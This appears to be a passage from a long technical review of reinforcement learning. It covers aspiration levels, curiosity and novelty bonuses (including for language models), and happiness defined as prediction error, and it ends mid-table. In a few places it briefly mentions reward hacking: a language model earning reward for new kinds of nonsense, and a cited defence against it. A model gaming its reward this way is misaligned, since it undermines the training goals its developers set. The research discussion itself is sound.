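Dubey and colleagues report these values and argue that a low estimate makes it easier for an agent to leave when the food moves elsewhere. Suppose each agent's estimate has settled, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent has some untried action whose estimate is still 0. Under the learning rule, the agent with only an aspiration level stays for 52 steps without food before the untried action looks better, while the agent with both terms stays for 7. The estimate of the agent that learns from r alone shrinks by a thousandth of its value at each step and never reaches 0, so that agent leaves only by a random move. It soon returns, because the neighbouring squares also have high estimates by then.

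The first missed meal produces an error of −1 for both the agent that learns from r alone and the agent with only an aspiration level, so the aspiration level doesn't increase the disappointment. It does reduce how far the estimate has to fall.

### Subtracting the expectation shortens the horizon

Subtracting Q from the reward also makes an agent more short-sighted, a consequence that the article itself does not draw. Consider an agent that learns from r − wQ, and let Q′ be its estimate for the best action in the next state. When learning has settled,

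Q = r − wQ + γQ′

Moving the Q terms to one side and dividing by 1 + w gives

Q = r/(1 + w) + [γ/(1 + w)]Q′

This is the usual equation with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w) instead of γ. All rewards are also divided by 1 + w, which does not affect which action looks best. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the effective discount factor is 0.495.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 on the first step or wait for a reward of 4 on the third. An ordinary agent values the delayed reward at 0.99² × 4 = 3.92, so it waits. An agent that learns only from r − Q values the immediate reward at 1/2 = 0.5. Its estimate for the delayed reward is 4/2 = 2 at the last step, 0.99 × 2/2 = 0.99 one step earlier, and 0.99 × 0.99/2 = 0.49 at the start. It therefore takes the immediate reward and gives up 3 points of task reward.

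A policy-gradient baseline would not change the choice in this way, because it does not depend on the action. Potential-based shaping would not either, because it adds back the next state's potential.

The match with an ordinary agent holds during learning too. Each update changes the estimate by

α(r − wQ + γQ′ − Q) = α(1 + w) × [r/(1 + w) + γQ′/(1 + w) − Q]

The agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Q-learner with a shorter horizon and a learning rate of α(1 + w). In the world where the food moves, the best agent that learned only from r − Q had a weight w of 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.9. This gave it an effective discount factor of 0.52 and an effective learning rate of 1.71, so every update overshot its target.

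No ordinary agent in the experiment could have had these settings, because the search capped fixed learning rates at 0.9 and kept every agent's discount factor at 0.99. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine in detail how discounting interacts with expectations. Showing that expectations offer something more would require an agent that uses them to beat an ordinary agent with a discount factor of about 0.5. A short horizon is also less of a handicap on a small grid, where a table can store tiny differences in value, than for a neural network that has to estimate them.

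### An aspiration level is an optimistic start

A fixed aspiration level also has an ordinary equivalent. In a task that never ends, subtracting ρ from every reward lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, c = ρ/(1 − γ). One agent learns from r − ρ and starts with estimates of 0, while another learns from r and starts with estimates of c. If the first agent's estimates are Q and Q′, the second agent's are Q + c and Q′ + c, and its error is

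r + γ(Q′ + c) − (Q + c) = r − (1 − γ)c + γQ′ − Q = r − ρ + γQ′ − Q

which is the first agent's error. The same experience therefore changes both agents' estimates by the same amount, and the second agent's remain higher by exactly c. Since adding c to every estimate does not change which action looks best, the two agents behave identically.

This is a special case of Wiewiora's theorem on shaping and initial Q-values, with a potential of c in every state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the theorem's conditions unrealistically strict, because the two learners must have the same sequence of experiences. This requirement is not very restrictive here, because both agents have the same probability of making each choice from the first step onwards. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues,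 2022) derives the same shift of c and extends the argument to neural networks.

With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the food forever is worth 100, and an aspiration level of 0.9 is the same as starting every estimate at 90. Starting with high estimates is a standard exploration method called *optimistic initialisation*, which makes any action look promising until the agent has tried it.

The combined reward reduces to the same ordinary settings. The next table applies both results to the corridor. Its last column shows the agent's own estimate for the food, which is the food's value in the equivalent ordinary agent minus the starting value.

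| Training reward | Equivalent discount factor | Equivalent learning rate | Equivalent starting value | Value of the food | Agent's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.99 | α | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| r − ρ | 0.99 | α | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| (r − Q) + (r − ρ) | 0.495 | 2α | 0.94 | 1.98 | 1.04 |

Dubey and colleagues also compared aspiration levels with optimistic initialisation and concluded that relative comparison "cannot be reduced to" it. But the two are algebraically equivalent when the aspiration level is fixed, the task never ends, and the starting value is exactly ρ/(1 − γ). A test would find a difference if it used another starting value or if the aspiration level changed during the agent's life. The gridworlds had no final state, so the only benefit of a fixed aspiration level on its own was ordinary exploration.

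Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that uninformed agents can search for a goal efficiently if they either pay a penalty for every action or start with suitable values. Wiewiora notes that without either, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

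Subtracting a constant is still useful when starting values are hard to set. A neural network has no table where one can enter a starting value, such as 90, for every action, including actions in states the agent has never visited. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divided all rewards by the size of the first non-zero reward and subtracted 1 − γ at every step. An estimate of 0 then means that the agent expects one more reward as large as the first. This helped in the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road to score.

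The same subtraction would reward finishing early in games that end, so Machado and colleagues add a final penalty equal to the sum of the penalties the agent would have received by playing until the time limit. Sun and colleagues found that lowering all rewards worked better in a maze than adding a bonus for rarely visited states. An agent receives this bonus only after visiting a new state, whereas the optimism created by lowering rewards makes the state attractive beforehand. The method is still in use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a version that adapts the size of the shift.

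### Standards that are too high

An aspiration level works best when the agent can just meet it. At a level of 0.9, the estimate for staying at the food settles at 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is above the estimate of 0 for an untried action, so the agent stays. At a level of 1.1, the estimate would settle at −10 and the agent would leave in search of something better. At a level of −0.1, even an empty square yields a reward of 0.1, and Dubey and colleagues note that the agent would probably never find the food.

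The best levels in their search follow this pattern. When the agent could stay at the food, the best level was 0.9, and the agent averaged 0.84 per step over its life. When each meal moved it elsewhere, the best level was 0.05, and it averaged 0.06. For shaped rewards, Müller and Kudenko similarly recommend a starting value just below what the best action will earn but above what the others will. To choose such a number, a designer has to know roughly how well the agent can do.

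On the 13×13 grid, even with the best fixed level, the agent learned to find the food but later came to avoid it. One agent in the square next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Dubey and colleagues suggest that this happened because, after each meal, the agent had to start again from squares it had already visited many times. Every visit had lowered its estimates for those squares, so eating returned it to squares with low estimates.

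They reproduced this in the corridor by raising the aspiration level to 0.6 from its best value of 0.2. The agent followed the right policy at step 20, the wrong one at steps 60 and 80, and the right one again at step 100. The corridor allows at most one meal every three steps, an average of 0.33, so no policy could have reached 0.6. An aspiration level of 0.6 is equivalent to a starting value of 60, although the best option is worth at most about 34. The aversion appears while that excess optimism wears off unevenly, fastest in the places the agent visits most. Machado and colleagues saw a related problem in the game Private Eye, where their optimistic agent took much longer to recognise a bad state.

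Subtracting the expectation prevented the aversion, which also follows from the shorter horizon. In a place that never gives a reward, an aspiration level of 0.6 on its own drives the estimate Q down to −60. With r − Q, the reward minus that estimate, added at a weight of 1, the estimate falls only to −0.59.

Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also raised the average score, from 132 to 145 in a simplified version of the large grid. Dubey and colleagues write that this agent beat the one with both terms, but they give the same mean and standard deviation for the two, so one set of figures is presumably a misprint.

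All these agents still try to maximize reward, even after reaching their aspiration level. The project *aspiration based q learning* instead uses "aspiration" for a design in which the agent aims for a certain expected total rather than the maximum. Its preliminary results were promising for simple choices between options but fell short in more complex environments.

### Ten slot machines

Dubey and colleagues then studied a simpler problem, in which an agent chooses among ten slot machines 5,000 times. The best machine pays 1 on average and the others average between −1 and 0.9, but individual payouts vary a lot at random.

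| Agent | Total task reward |
|---|---|
| Learns from r, chooses at random 10% of the time | 4,384 |
| Fixed aspiration level of 3.5 | 4,649 |
| Aspiration level that rises from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 choices | 4,796 |
| Upper Confidence Bound, a standard method that favours machines it has tried less often | 4,876 |

The fixed aspiration level has very little effect here. The agent's estimate for a machine is its average payout minus 3.5. After one try, that estimate is almost always below 0, so the agent goes on to try every machine once. From then on, subtracting 3.5 from every average cannot affect the choice, so the agent picks the machine with the best average so far.

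Much of its lead comes from the other agent's random choices, which continue for all 5,000 rounds. They account for about 470 of the 616 points separating that agent from a perfect score.

In another version, all ten machines paid nearly the same amount, and the aspiration level did not improve the score. The agent's training reward was still about −2.5 per choice. Dubey and colleagues compare this to the "paradox of choice", in which people with many similar options end up dissatisfied. But their search excluded aspiration levels below 0.5, so the designer could not choose 0 to prevent the dissatisfaction.

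When every machine's average payout drifted throughout the agent's life, an agent whose aspiration level started at 1.5 and rose by 0.005 with every choice earned a total of 34,609, compared with 32,220 when learning from r alone and 30,880 with a fixed aspiration level. No starting value can reproduce this effect. If the agent last tried a machine 1,000 choices ago, its estimate for that machine dates from when the aspiration level was 5 points lower, so the machine now looks up to 5 points better by comparison. The rising level therefore works as a bonus for neglected options, which is useful when those options may have improved. By the end, the aspiration level was 26.5, although the agent earned an average of only about 7 per choice.

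### Why people might adapt

Dubey and colleagues conclude that it may be best for agents to be somewhat unhappy, "caught in a cycle of never-ending wants and desires". This conclusion depends on their assumption that an agent's happiness at each moment is its training reward. The assumption has some support from research on people. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* found that happiness during a gambling task followed recent expectations and prediction errors, not total earnings.

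But the equivalence between aspiration levels and starting values weakens the conclusion. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 receives 0.1 per step at the food and −0.9 on an empty square. An agent that starts with estimates of 90 receives 1 at the food and 0 on an empty square. It makes the same choices and so performs just as well, but by the assumption above it is much happier. The simulations therefore show that exploration is valuable, but not that an agent must be dissatisfied to explore.

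Evolution might still have used dissatisfaction to keep animals searching. A brain, like a neural network, has no table of starting values for situations it has never met, so making familiar rewards feel worse may be an easier way to do this. The simulations are compatible with this idea but do not test it. The simulated agents also lacked curiosity and a map of the world, which both help animals explore, and Dubey and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in more realistic settings.

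Another evolutionary explanation comes from the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker, who argued in 2007 that if people can feel only a limited range of happiness and cannot tell very similar levels apart, evolution would favour feelings that depend on comparisons. A limited scale is most informative when it covers the outcomes a person is likely to face, much as Tobler and colleagues argued for dopamine neurons. On this account, adaptation helps people distinguish between options, whether or not it makes them explore. In *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016), Gao and Edelman studied how happiness might evolve, including the effect of comparing oneself with one's social circle.

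Each of Dubey and colleagues' agents was alone in its environment, and the designer set its aspiration level. The agents therefore made no social comparisons, although *Always wanting more makes humans better learners* (Advanced Science News, 2022) reported that their rewards depended on how other robots performed.

The model also predicts more adaptation than the lottery studies found. An agent that learns only from r − Q, with a weight of 1, receives a training reward of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 per step once its estimate for staying at the food has settled. That is almost complete adaptation, whereas the Swedish winners were still more satisfied after more than a decade. Life satisfaction may correspond to something other than momentary reward, such as an estimate of how well life is going overall, but the model has no separate term for it.

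Later research by Molinaro and Collins suggests that people set themselves a goal in each situation. If so, their aspiration level changes with the situation, whereas most of the model's simulations used a fixed number. Dubey and colleagues suggested studying agents that learn their own aspiration levels. Reward centring, which Wan and colleagues later tested on larger problems, comes close to this by subtracting the agent's average reward from each reward. But an agent that has earned nothing has an average reward of 0, so subtracting it would not have helped the agents in the gridworlds find their first meal.

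## Curiosity rewards that fade with familiarity

An aspiration level makes an agent explore by lowering every reward equally. A designer can also reward the agent for visiting new places, with a bonus that shrinks as each place becomes familiar. This novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward because the agent computes it from its own experience, and its decline resembles habituation in animals.

### How a response wears off

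The leaves of the sensitive plant *Mimosa* fold up when touched, but after many touches they open again and stay open. Folding interferes with photosynthesis, so the plant gains by ignoring harmless rain. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) uses this example and calls habituation arguably the simplest and most ancient form of learning. Even *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, habituates.

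A habituated response returns if the stimulus is withheld for a while. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, fruit flies that had stopped jumping at an odour had fully recovered about an hour after the last trial. A changed stimulus also brings a response, which shows that the animal is not simply tired. A strong, unrelated stimulus can restore the response to the old one, an effect called dishabituation.

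Animals can habituate to rewards too. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats whose only reward for responding was a light turning on at the front of their chamber. Their response rate fell steadily over half an hour. When the experimenters moved the light to the back, the rate rose above its baseline level. A light meets no bodily need, so satiation does not explain the decline.

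The physiologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed that an animal compares each stimulus with what it expects and responds to the difference. In Gershman's model, the animal instead estimates how likely the stimulus is to signal danger. Repetition makes the animal more certain that a weak stimulus is harmless, so its response fades. With a strong stimulus, the animal becomes more certain of danger and its response grows, as it does in experiments.

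### An equation and a robot

In 1976 James Stanley published a simple equation for habituation:

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here y is the strength of the response, y₀ is its original strength, and S is the stimulus, which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The constant α sets how strongly the response returns towards y₀, and a larger τ slows both decline and recovery. With y₀ = 1, α = 1.05 and τ = 3.33, a constant stimulus reduces y from 1 to 0.74 after one unit of time and 0.24 after five. The response never reaches 0 because the two terms on the right balance when y is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.048.

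These values come from a robot built in 2000. In *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro had it follow a corridor wall for 10 metres and take readings from 16 sonar sensors every 10 centimetres. A network of 100 artificial neurons sorted the readings into types. Each type had its own connection to an output neuron. That connection weakened according to Stanley's equation, and its strength measured the novelty of the reading.

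Novelty above the resting level totaled 9.17 on the first run and 0.30 by the sixth. The researchers then opened a door, and the total rose to 1.44, with all the new activity at the doorway. After two more learning runs, it fell to 0.01. In a second, similar corridor, the trained robot registered 3.38 and a robot trained in a large open space registered 27.09.

This first version never forgot anything. In *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, the same team let unused connections recover, with τ = 100, so that a fully habituated feature became novel again after about 280 readings. As this robot got used to the open door, the closed door became increasingly novel to it. The robot in *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* also turned towards whatever was most novel. In reinforcement learning, adding novelty to the training reward means the agent can learn whole routes to unfamiliar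 places.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has been in state s:

bonus = 1/√N(s)

The table compares it with the response in Stanley's equation, using the robot's constants and one unit of time per visit.

| Visit | Count bonus | Response under Stanley's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

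Habituation typically follows an exponential curve, which *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists as one of habituation's defining properties. The count bonus declines much more slowly. It uses a square root because the error in an average of N measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly tracks the agent's remaining uncertainty about a place. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this form to algorithms from 2008 with guarantees on how fast they learn. Some later methods use 1/N instead. Neither bonus grows back over time, so a place the agent has not visited for a long time still counts as familiar even if it has changed.

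The bonus fades only if states repeat, but a camera image almost never repeats exactly, so every count would stay at 1. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues therefore introduced the pseudo-count, which estimates an image's familiarity from how much a predictor's probability for it changes after training on it once. If the probability rises from 10% to 11%, the image is about as familiar as one seen 9 times in 89 observations, because 8.9/89 = 0.10 and 9.9/90 = 0.11.

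### Paying for wrong predictions

A designer can also have the agent learn a model that predicts the next state, and reward it for the model's mistakes:

bonus = ‖predicted s′ − actual s′‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two. The bonus fades as the model learns what each action does, but it persists where the outcome depends on chance or the model is too small to learn the pattern. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a well-known version from 2017, predicts learned features of the next state, so the error can also persist if those features keep changing during training.

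Random network distillation, from 2018, replaces the prediction of the future with an arbitrary exercise. One neural network, T, has random parameters that never change. A second network, P, learns to reproduce T's output for the states the agent visits:

bonus = ‖P(s) − T(s)‖²

T's output is arbitrary but fixed for each state, so P can learn it with practice. The error is high for unfamiliar states and low for familiar ones. Random jumps between familiar states do not keep it high, but a stream of images that are all new can. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) uses this bonus to make teams of agents explore. To guard against reward hacking, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reverses the bonus's sign, steering a language model away from answers unfamiliar to its reward model.

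### The noisy television

An agent that earns reward for surprise can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

For a small example, suppose a lamp is always red and a television shows red or blue at random. The agent estimates the chance of a colour as (times seen + 1)/(looks + 2). Its surprise at a colour is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it had given that colour. Its *learning progress* is the amount by which the new observation improves its prediction of that same observation:

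bonus = log₂ p(after learning) − log₂ p(before learning)

On the first look, both devices give a surprise of 1 bit. In the later rows, the television has shown each colour equally often up to that point.

| Look | Lamp, surprise | Lamp, progress | Television, surprise | Television, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.415 | 1 | 0.415 |
| 11 | 0.126 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.107 |
| 99 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.014 |

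An agent rewarded for surprise would watch a television forever if its images had no pattern. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress, which is the improvement in the agent's predictions. This reward fades at the television because there is no pattern to learn, and it fades at a lamp that follows a pattern once the agent has learned that pattern. An agent that forgets the pattern could earn the reward again by relearning it.

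Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, turned the noisy television into a theorem:

expected surprise = information gain + remaining randomness

*Information gain* is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. It excludes randomness that would still surprise an agent that knew the environment perfectly. Caron and colleagues proved that bonuses based on information gain fall to zero as the agent becomes certain about how the environment works. Their planning method, which uses these bonuses, did much better than the alternatives on tasks with rare rewards.

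Exact information gain is hard to compute because it requires a probability for every way the environment might work, and learning progress normally requires retraining a model after each observation. Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a method that needs less computation, using a frozen sequence model that adapts to a new environment from the history in its input. They proved that no reward built from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals information gain in every environment. Their best candidate scores an observation by how much it improves the predictions of everything that follows. This score is biased because an observation can improve predictions without revealing anything new about how the environment works. For example, today's weather helps predict tomorrow's even for someone who already knows how weather works. The bias disappears when each result depends only on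 the agent's action, as in a series of separate experiments.

### The machine with an alarm

Even a bonus that fades may reward the wrong experience. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) asked what an agent would do if it maximised each bonus perfectly. Their main example is a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays dark. In play mode, each button press makes the display show digits and colours chosen by a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

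Inspecting provides more information than playing. An agent that has inspected knows the rule, so it can generate typical display outputs by tossing coins. An agent that chose to play cannot work out whether the alarm will ring, because the alarm may still ring after any length of silence.

An agent with a count bonus for each type of observation skips inspection whenever its score covers at least 64 steps, because varied observations earn a larger total bonus. For example, 100 sightings of one symbol earn 18.6 in total, while 25 sightings each of four symbols earn 34.6. Agents rewarded for surprise make the same choice, as do agents rewarded for *empowerment*, the influence that an agent's actions have on what it will observe.

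Information gain favours inspection if the agent discounts later rewards or counts only a fixed number of steps. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the earliest possible time, 1/8 to the next, and so on, for a total uncertainty of 2 bits. Inspection removes 1 bit immediately, while an agent that only waits gains both bits gradually. Without discounting or a time limit, inspecting and waiting yield the same total, so the preference for inspection disappears.

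Rewarding changes in belief can also lead an agent to choose to learn less. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four yes-or-no facts. One option reveals all four facts at once. The other reveals three of them one by one and never reveals the fourth. If the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent chooses the second. Information gain ranks them correctly, at 4 bits against 3. Viteri and colleagues proved that when the number of possible worlds is finite and each starts with a nonzero probability, total information gain always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher.

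These results concern perfect maximisers, and an agent in training may find information by chance that its bonus does not favour. The criterion also counts everything about the environment as worth knowing, but a designer with a particular task may not care whether the alarm rings.

### How much bonus, and for how long

An agent with a task usually learns from

training reward = task reward + η × bonus

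where η is the weight of the bonus. If the bonus never fades, it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can stay at some food for a task reward of 1 per step, or watch a television that shows one of four pictures at random and so provides 2 bits of surprise per step. With any η above 0.5, the best policy is to watch television forever. A count bonus does less lasting damage. With η = 5, an empty square pays more than the food's task reward for the first 24 visits, after which the food is better. Potential-based shaping would leave the best policy unchanged throughout, but novelty bonuses do not generally have that form.

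Designers therefore often reduce η during training. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used evolutionary algorithms to find the schedule. The agents received the task reward plus three bonuses: a count bonus for novelty, an "agency" bonus for actions that changed something about the agent (such as its position), and a bonus for being near the goal. Four algorithms searched for the best schedule of weights for the three bonuses, scoring each schedule by task reward alone. Ten new agents then trained on each algorithm's best schedule in a 6×6 version of DoorKey and in KeyCorridor, a similar game.

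| Schedule | Mean score, DoorKey | Mean score, KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Best of the four evolved schedules | 0.744 | 0.902 |
| Worst of the four evolved schedules | 0.672 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency first, then novelty, then nearness | 0 | 0 |
| Nearness first, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

All the evolved schedules gave novelty the largest weight at the start, but they differed later in training. In DoorKey, three of the four also ended with novelty weighted most, while the most successful one gave nearness the largest weight in the last third of training. The evidence for any particular schedule is weak, because the best schedule's lead in DoorKey is only about one and a half times its standard error, and in KeyCorridor the search never improved on its first random batch. The zeros for equal weights may have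 a simple cause that the study did not test. The agency and nearness bonuses do not fade, and reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent might collect more reward by delaying reaching the goal.

The order of agency, novelty and nearness, which imitates human development from infancy to adolescence, failed completely. Fading curiosity may not explain how animals explore either. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies on 20 different intrinsic rewards and compared them with real flies walking on a ball in the dark. A method called DIAYN, which rewards an agent for developing distinguishable behaviours, best matched the real flies in both movement and brain activity. Flies in the dark have little to be curious about, so this is a limited test. But the paper also cites experiments in which mice preferred highly varied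 stimuli even after they had become familiar.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Exploration is difficult for language models because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, training often rewards only the final answer. A model can only reinforce solutions that it happens to produce. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tried to widen the range with random network distillation, applied to the model's internal activity while it solved mathematical problems. Their reward was

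training reward = correctness + λ × novelty, with novelty counted only for correct answers

plus a small penalty for excessive length. When they paid the bonus for wrong answers as well, training became unstable, because the model could earn reward for new kinds of nonsense.

Even with this restriction, adding the bonus directly to standard training made answers more varied but slightly worse at mathematics, and the model lost some general knowledge. The reward covers only mathematics, so it does not measure or correct such losses. Punjwani and Goldblum therefore trained a separate explorer model with the bonus, kept up to 500 of its correct solutions, and used them to teach a student model that never received the bonus. After one round, the student beat a model trained the standard way for four times as many steps. In a four-round version, they lowered λ from 0.75 to 0.25. Using two models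 avoids a biased final policy without requiring the bonus to fade, because nobody uses the explorer afterwards.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a curiosity bonus directly to a model that writes programs to attack open mathematical problems and continues to learn from its attempts. A small network predicts how the model's internal state will change with each token. When the model picks a token other than its most likely choices, it receives a bonus based on the prediction error. The weight of the bonus falls during training, but only to a fixed minimum. Averaged over three runs, the bonus improved results on five of six problems, by up to 18.3%, and on the sixth the model matched the best known result.

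Feng and colleagues caution that a high prediction error does not prove that an idea is new, because it may reflect a weak predictor or a shifting internal state. The bonus could also fade when nothing has become familiar, because the features and the predictor learn together and could reduce the error to zero by making all features constant.

Researchers disagree about which answers should earn a bonus. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for consulting a textbook, but only if its final answer is right. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) includes, as a comparison method, a novelty reward that the agent earns when it fails, which encourages it to try something else.

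Several recent bonuses do not fade with familiarity. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards an answer for differing from the other answers in the same batch, so a model that gave the same eight varied answers every time would keep earning the bonus. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between numerical summaries of answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct reasoning that a frozen earlier copy of the model would have been unlikely to produce. The copy is deliberately kept fixed, because a standard that changed with the model would drift towards whatever the model already does well.

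### Varied answers and curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that variety of this kind should not count as curiosity. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and improves those predictions from what it observes. It chooses actions that it expects will improve its predictions, and it keeps what it has learned after the text leaves its context window. If nobody has set it a topic, it must also choose what to investigate.

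An agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses, test them in any order and record the failures. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

By this standard, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a 2025 method that rewards a language model for answers to which it assigns low probability, measures the wrong thing, because the signal concerns the model's own output. Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills, stores what worked but does not choose actions to improve its predictions. The AI Scientist, which automates research projects, works within a framework that people have set. Amayuelas and colleagues judge three other systems to be much closer to curiosity. One of them, AutoDiscovery, measures how much a language model's belief in a hypothesis changes after an experiment on real data,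 and uses that change to guide its search.

One objection is that language models already learn from whatever enters their context. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that this can improve predictions, but reply that it does not make the model seek out informative observations, and that the improvement disappears once the context is gone.

This strict definition seems to exclude random network distillation, even in a gridworld, because that method predicts the output of a random network rather than the environment's response. It also excludes the bonuses of Punjwani and Goldblum and of Feng and colleagues, even though those bonuses improved results. The tests proposed in the argument are more useful. For example, when two actions have similar value for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove the intrinsic reward.

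A system may not need the theoretically best bonus to pass such tests. WorldLLM, another of the three systems, writes hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it acts. It worked best when it sought prediction errors. A version that sought learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

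## Prediction error as a measure of happiness and a guide to goals

The temporal-difference error shrinks as an agent learns what to expect, as a novelty bonus does, but it can also be negative. Some researchers have therefore proposed it as a definition of happiness, and one has proposed that agents use it to choose their goals.

### Happiness as a temporal-difference error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each step as

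happiness = r + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

Here h is the agent's history so far, h′ is the same history with the latest step added, and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of value, which may be wrong. When the current state contains everything relevant from the history, this is the familiar error δ. Daswani and Leike set aside whether a program feels anything. They want a theory of happiness in case some learning algorithms turn out to matter morally.

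They reject the simpler idea that happiness is reward. Suppose a designer adds 5 to every reward in a task that never ends. The best action is still best by the same margin, but if happiness were reward, the agent would be 5 points happier at every step. Under their definition, the increase has no lasting effect on happiness, because the agent's estimates rise until they cancel it.

Under Daswani and Leike's definition, doubling every reward doubles the agent's happiness. They therefore treat only the sign of happiness as meaningful, and they concede that the definition cannot compare amounts of happiness between agents, although they had hoped it could.

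The argument works against raw reward, but it does not show that prediction error is the only alternative. Reward minus the agent's average reward, the quantity used in reward centring, also stays the same when a designer adds a constant to every reward. By that measure, a good meal remains better than average however often the agent has eaten it.

### Payout and good news

Daswani and Leike split happiness into two parts:

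happiness = [r − expected r] + γ[V̂(h′) − expected V̂(h′)]

They call the first bracket "payout" and the second "good news". In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. If the drink is worth 1 more than she expected, the announcement lowers her estimate of the future's value from 100 to 20, and γ is 0.99, her happiness is 1 + 0.99 × (20 − 100) = −78.2. A person can also be unhappy while her rewards are rising. For example, a volunteer in a drug trial might feel better after every injection and conclude that she is getting the harmful drug instead of the placebo.

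Either part can be positive through luck or because the agent's expectations were too low. If an agent knows its environment perfectly, only luck can make its happiness differ from zero. Luck averages out, so its expected happiness is zero however good or bad the environment is. A Q-learning agent that has learned the optimal values but still makes random moves has an expected happiness of zero or below, because its estimates are based on always choosing the best action.

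Low expectations do not guarantee happiness either. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay in one state for a reward of 0 or move to another for a reward of −1. In the second state, it can get a reward of 2 per step. A pessimistic agent never moves, and its happiness stays at 0. A slightly optimistic agent moves, and its happiness is about −1 on that step and about 2 on the next. With their discount factor of 0.5 and learning rate of 0.1, its happiness then falls by 5% per step as it gets used to the rewards.

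In the same example, the agent's estimate for the better state rises from about 0 to 4, and each step raises it by the learning rate times that step's happiness. The happiness from staying in that state therefore adds up to 4/0.1 = 40. With a learning rate of 0.01 it would add up to 400, so, oddly, an agent that learned a tenth as fast would get ten times as much happiness from the same good fortune.

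### Ratings during a gambling game

The main human evidence comes from *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, a 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and three colleagues. While in a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated their happiness on a scale the researchers converted to 0–100. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their average happiness went from 60 at the start to 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

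Rutledge's team fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

happiness after trial t = w₀ + w₁Σγᵗ⁻ʲCRⱼ + w₂Σγᵗ⁻ʲEVⱼ + w₃Σγᵗ⁻ʲRPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the average payout of the gamble, if they chose that, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus EV. The forgetting factor γ makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a win just now. On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variance in a person's ratings.

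The next table shows the immediate effect on happiness, on a standardised scale. It uses the weights that Daswani and Leike quote from the scanner experiment: 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for the gamble's average payout and 0.8 for the prediction error.

| Event | CR | EV | RPE | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes £1 for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.52 |
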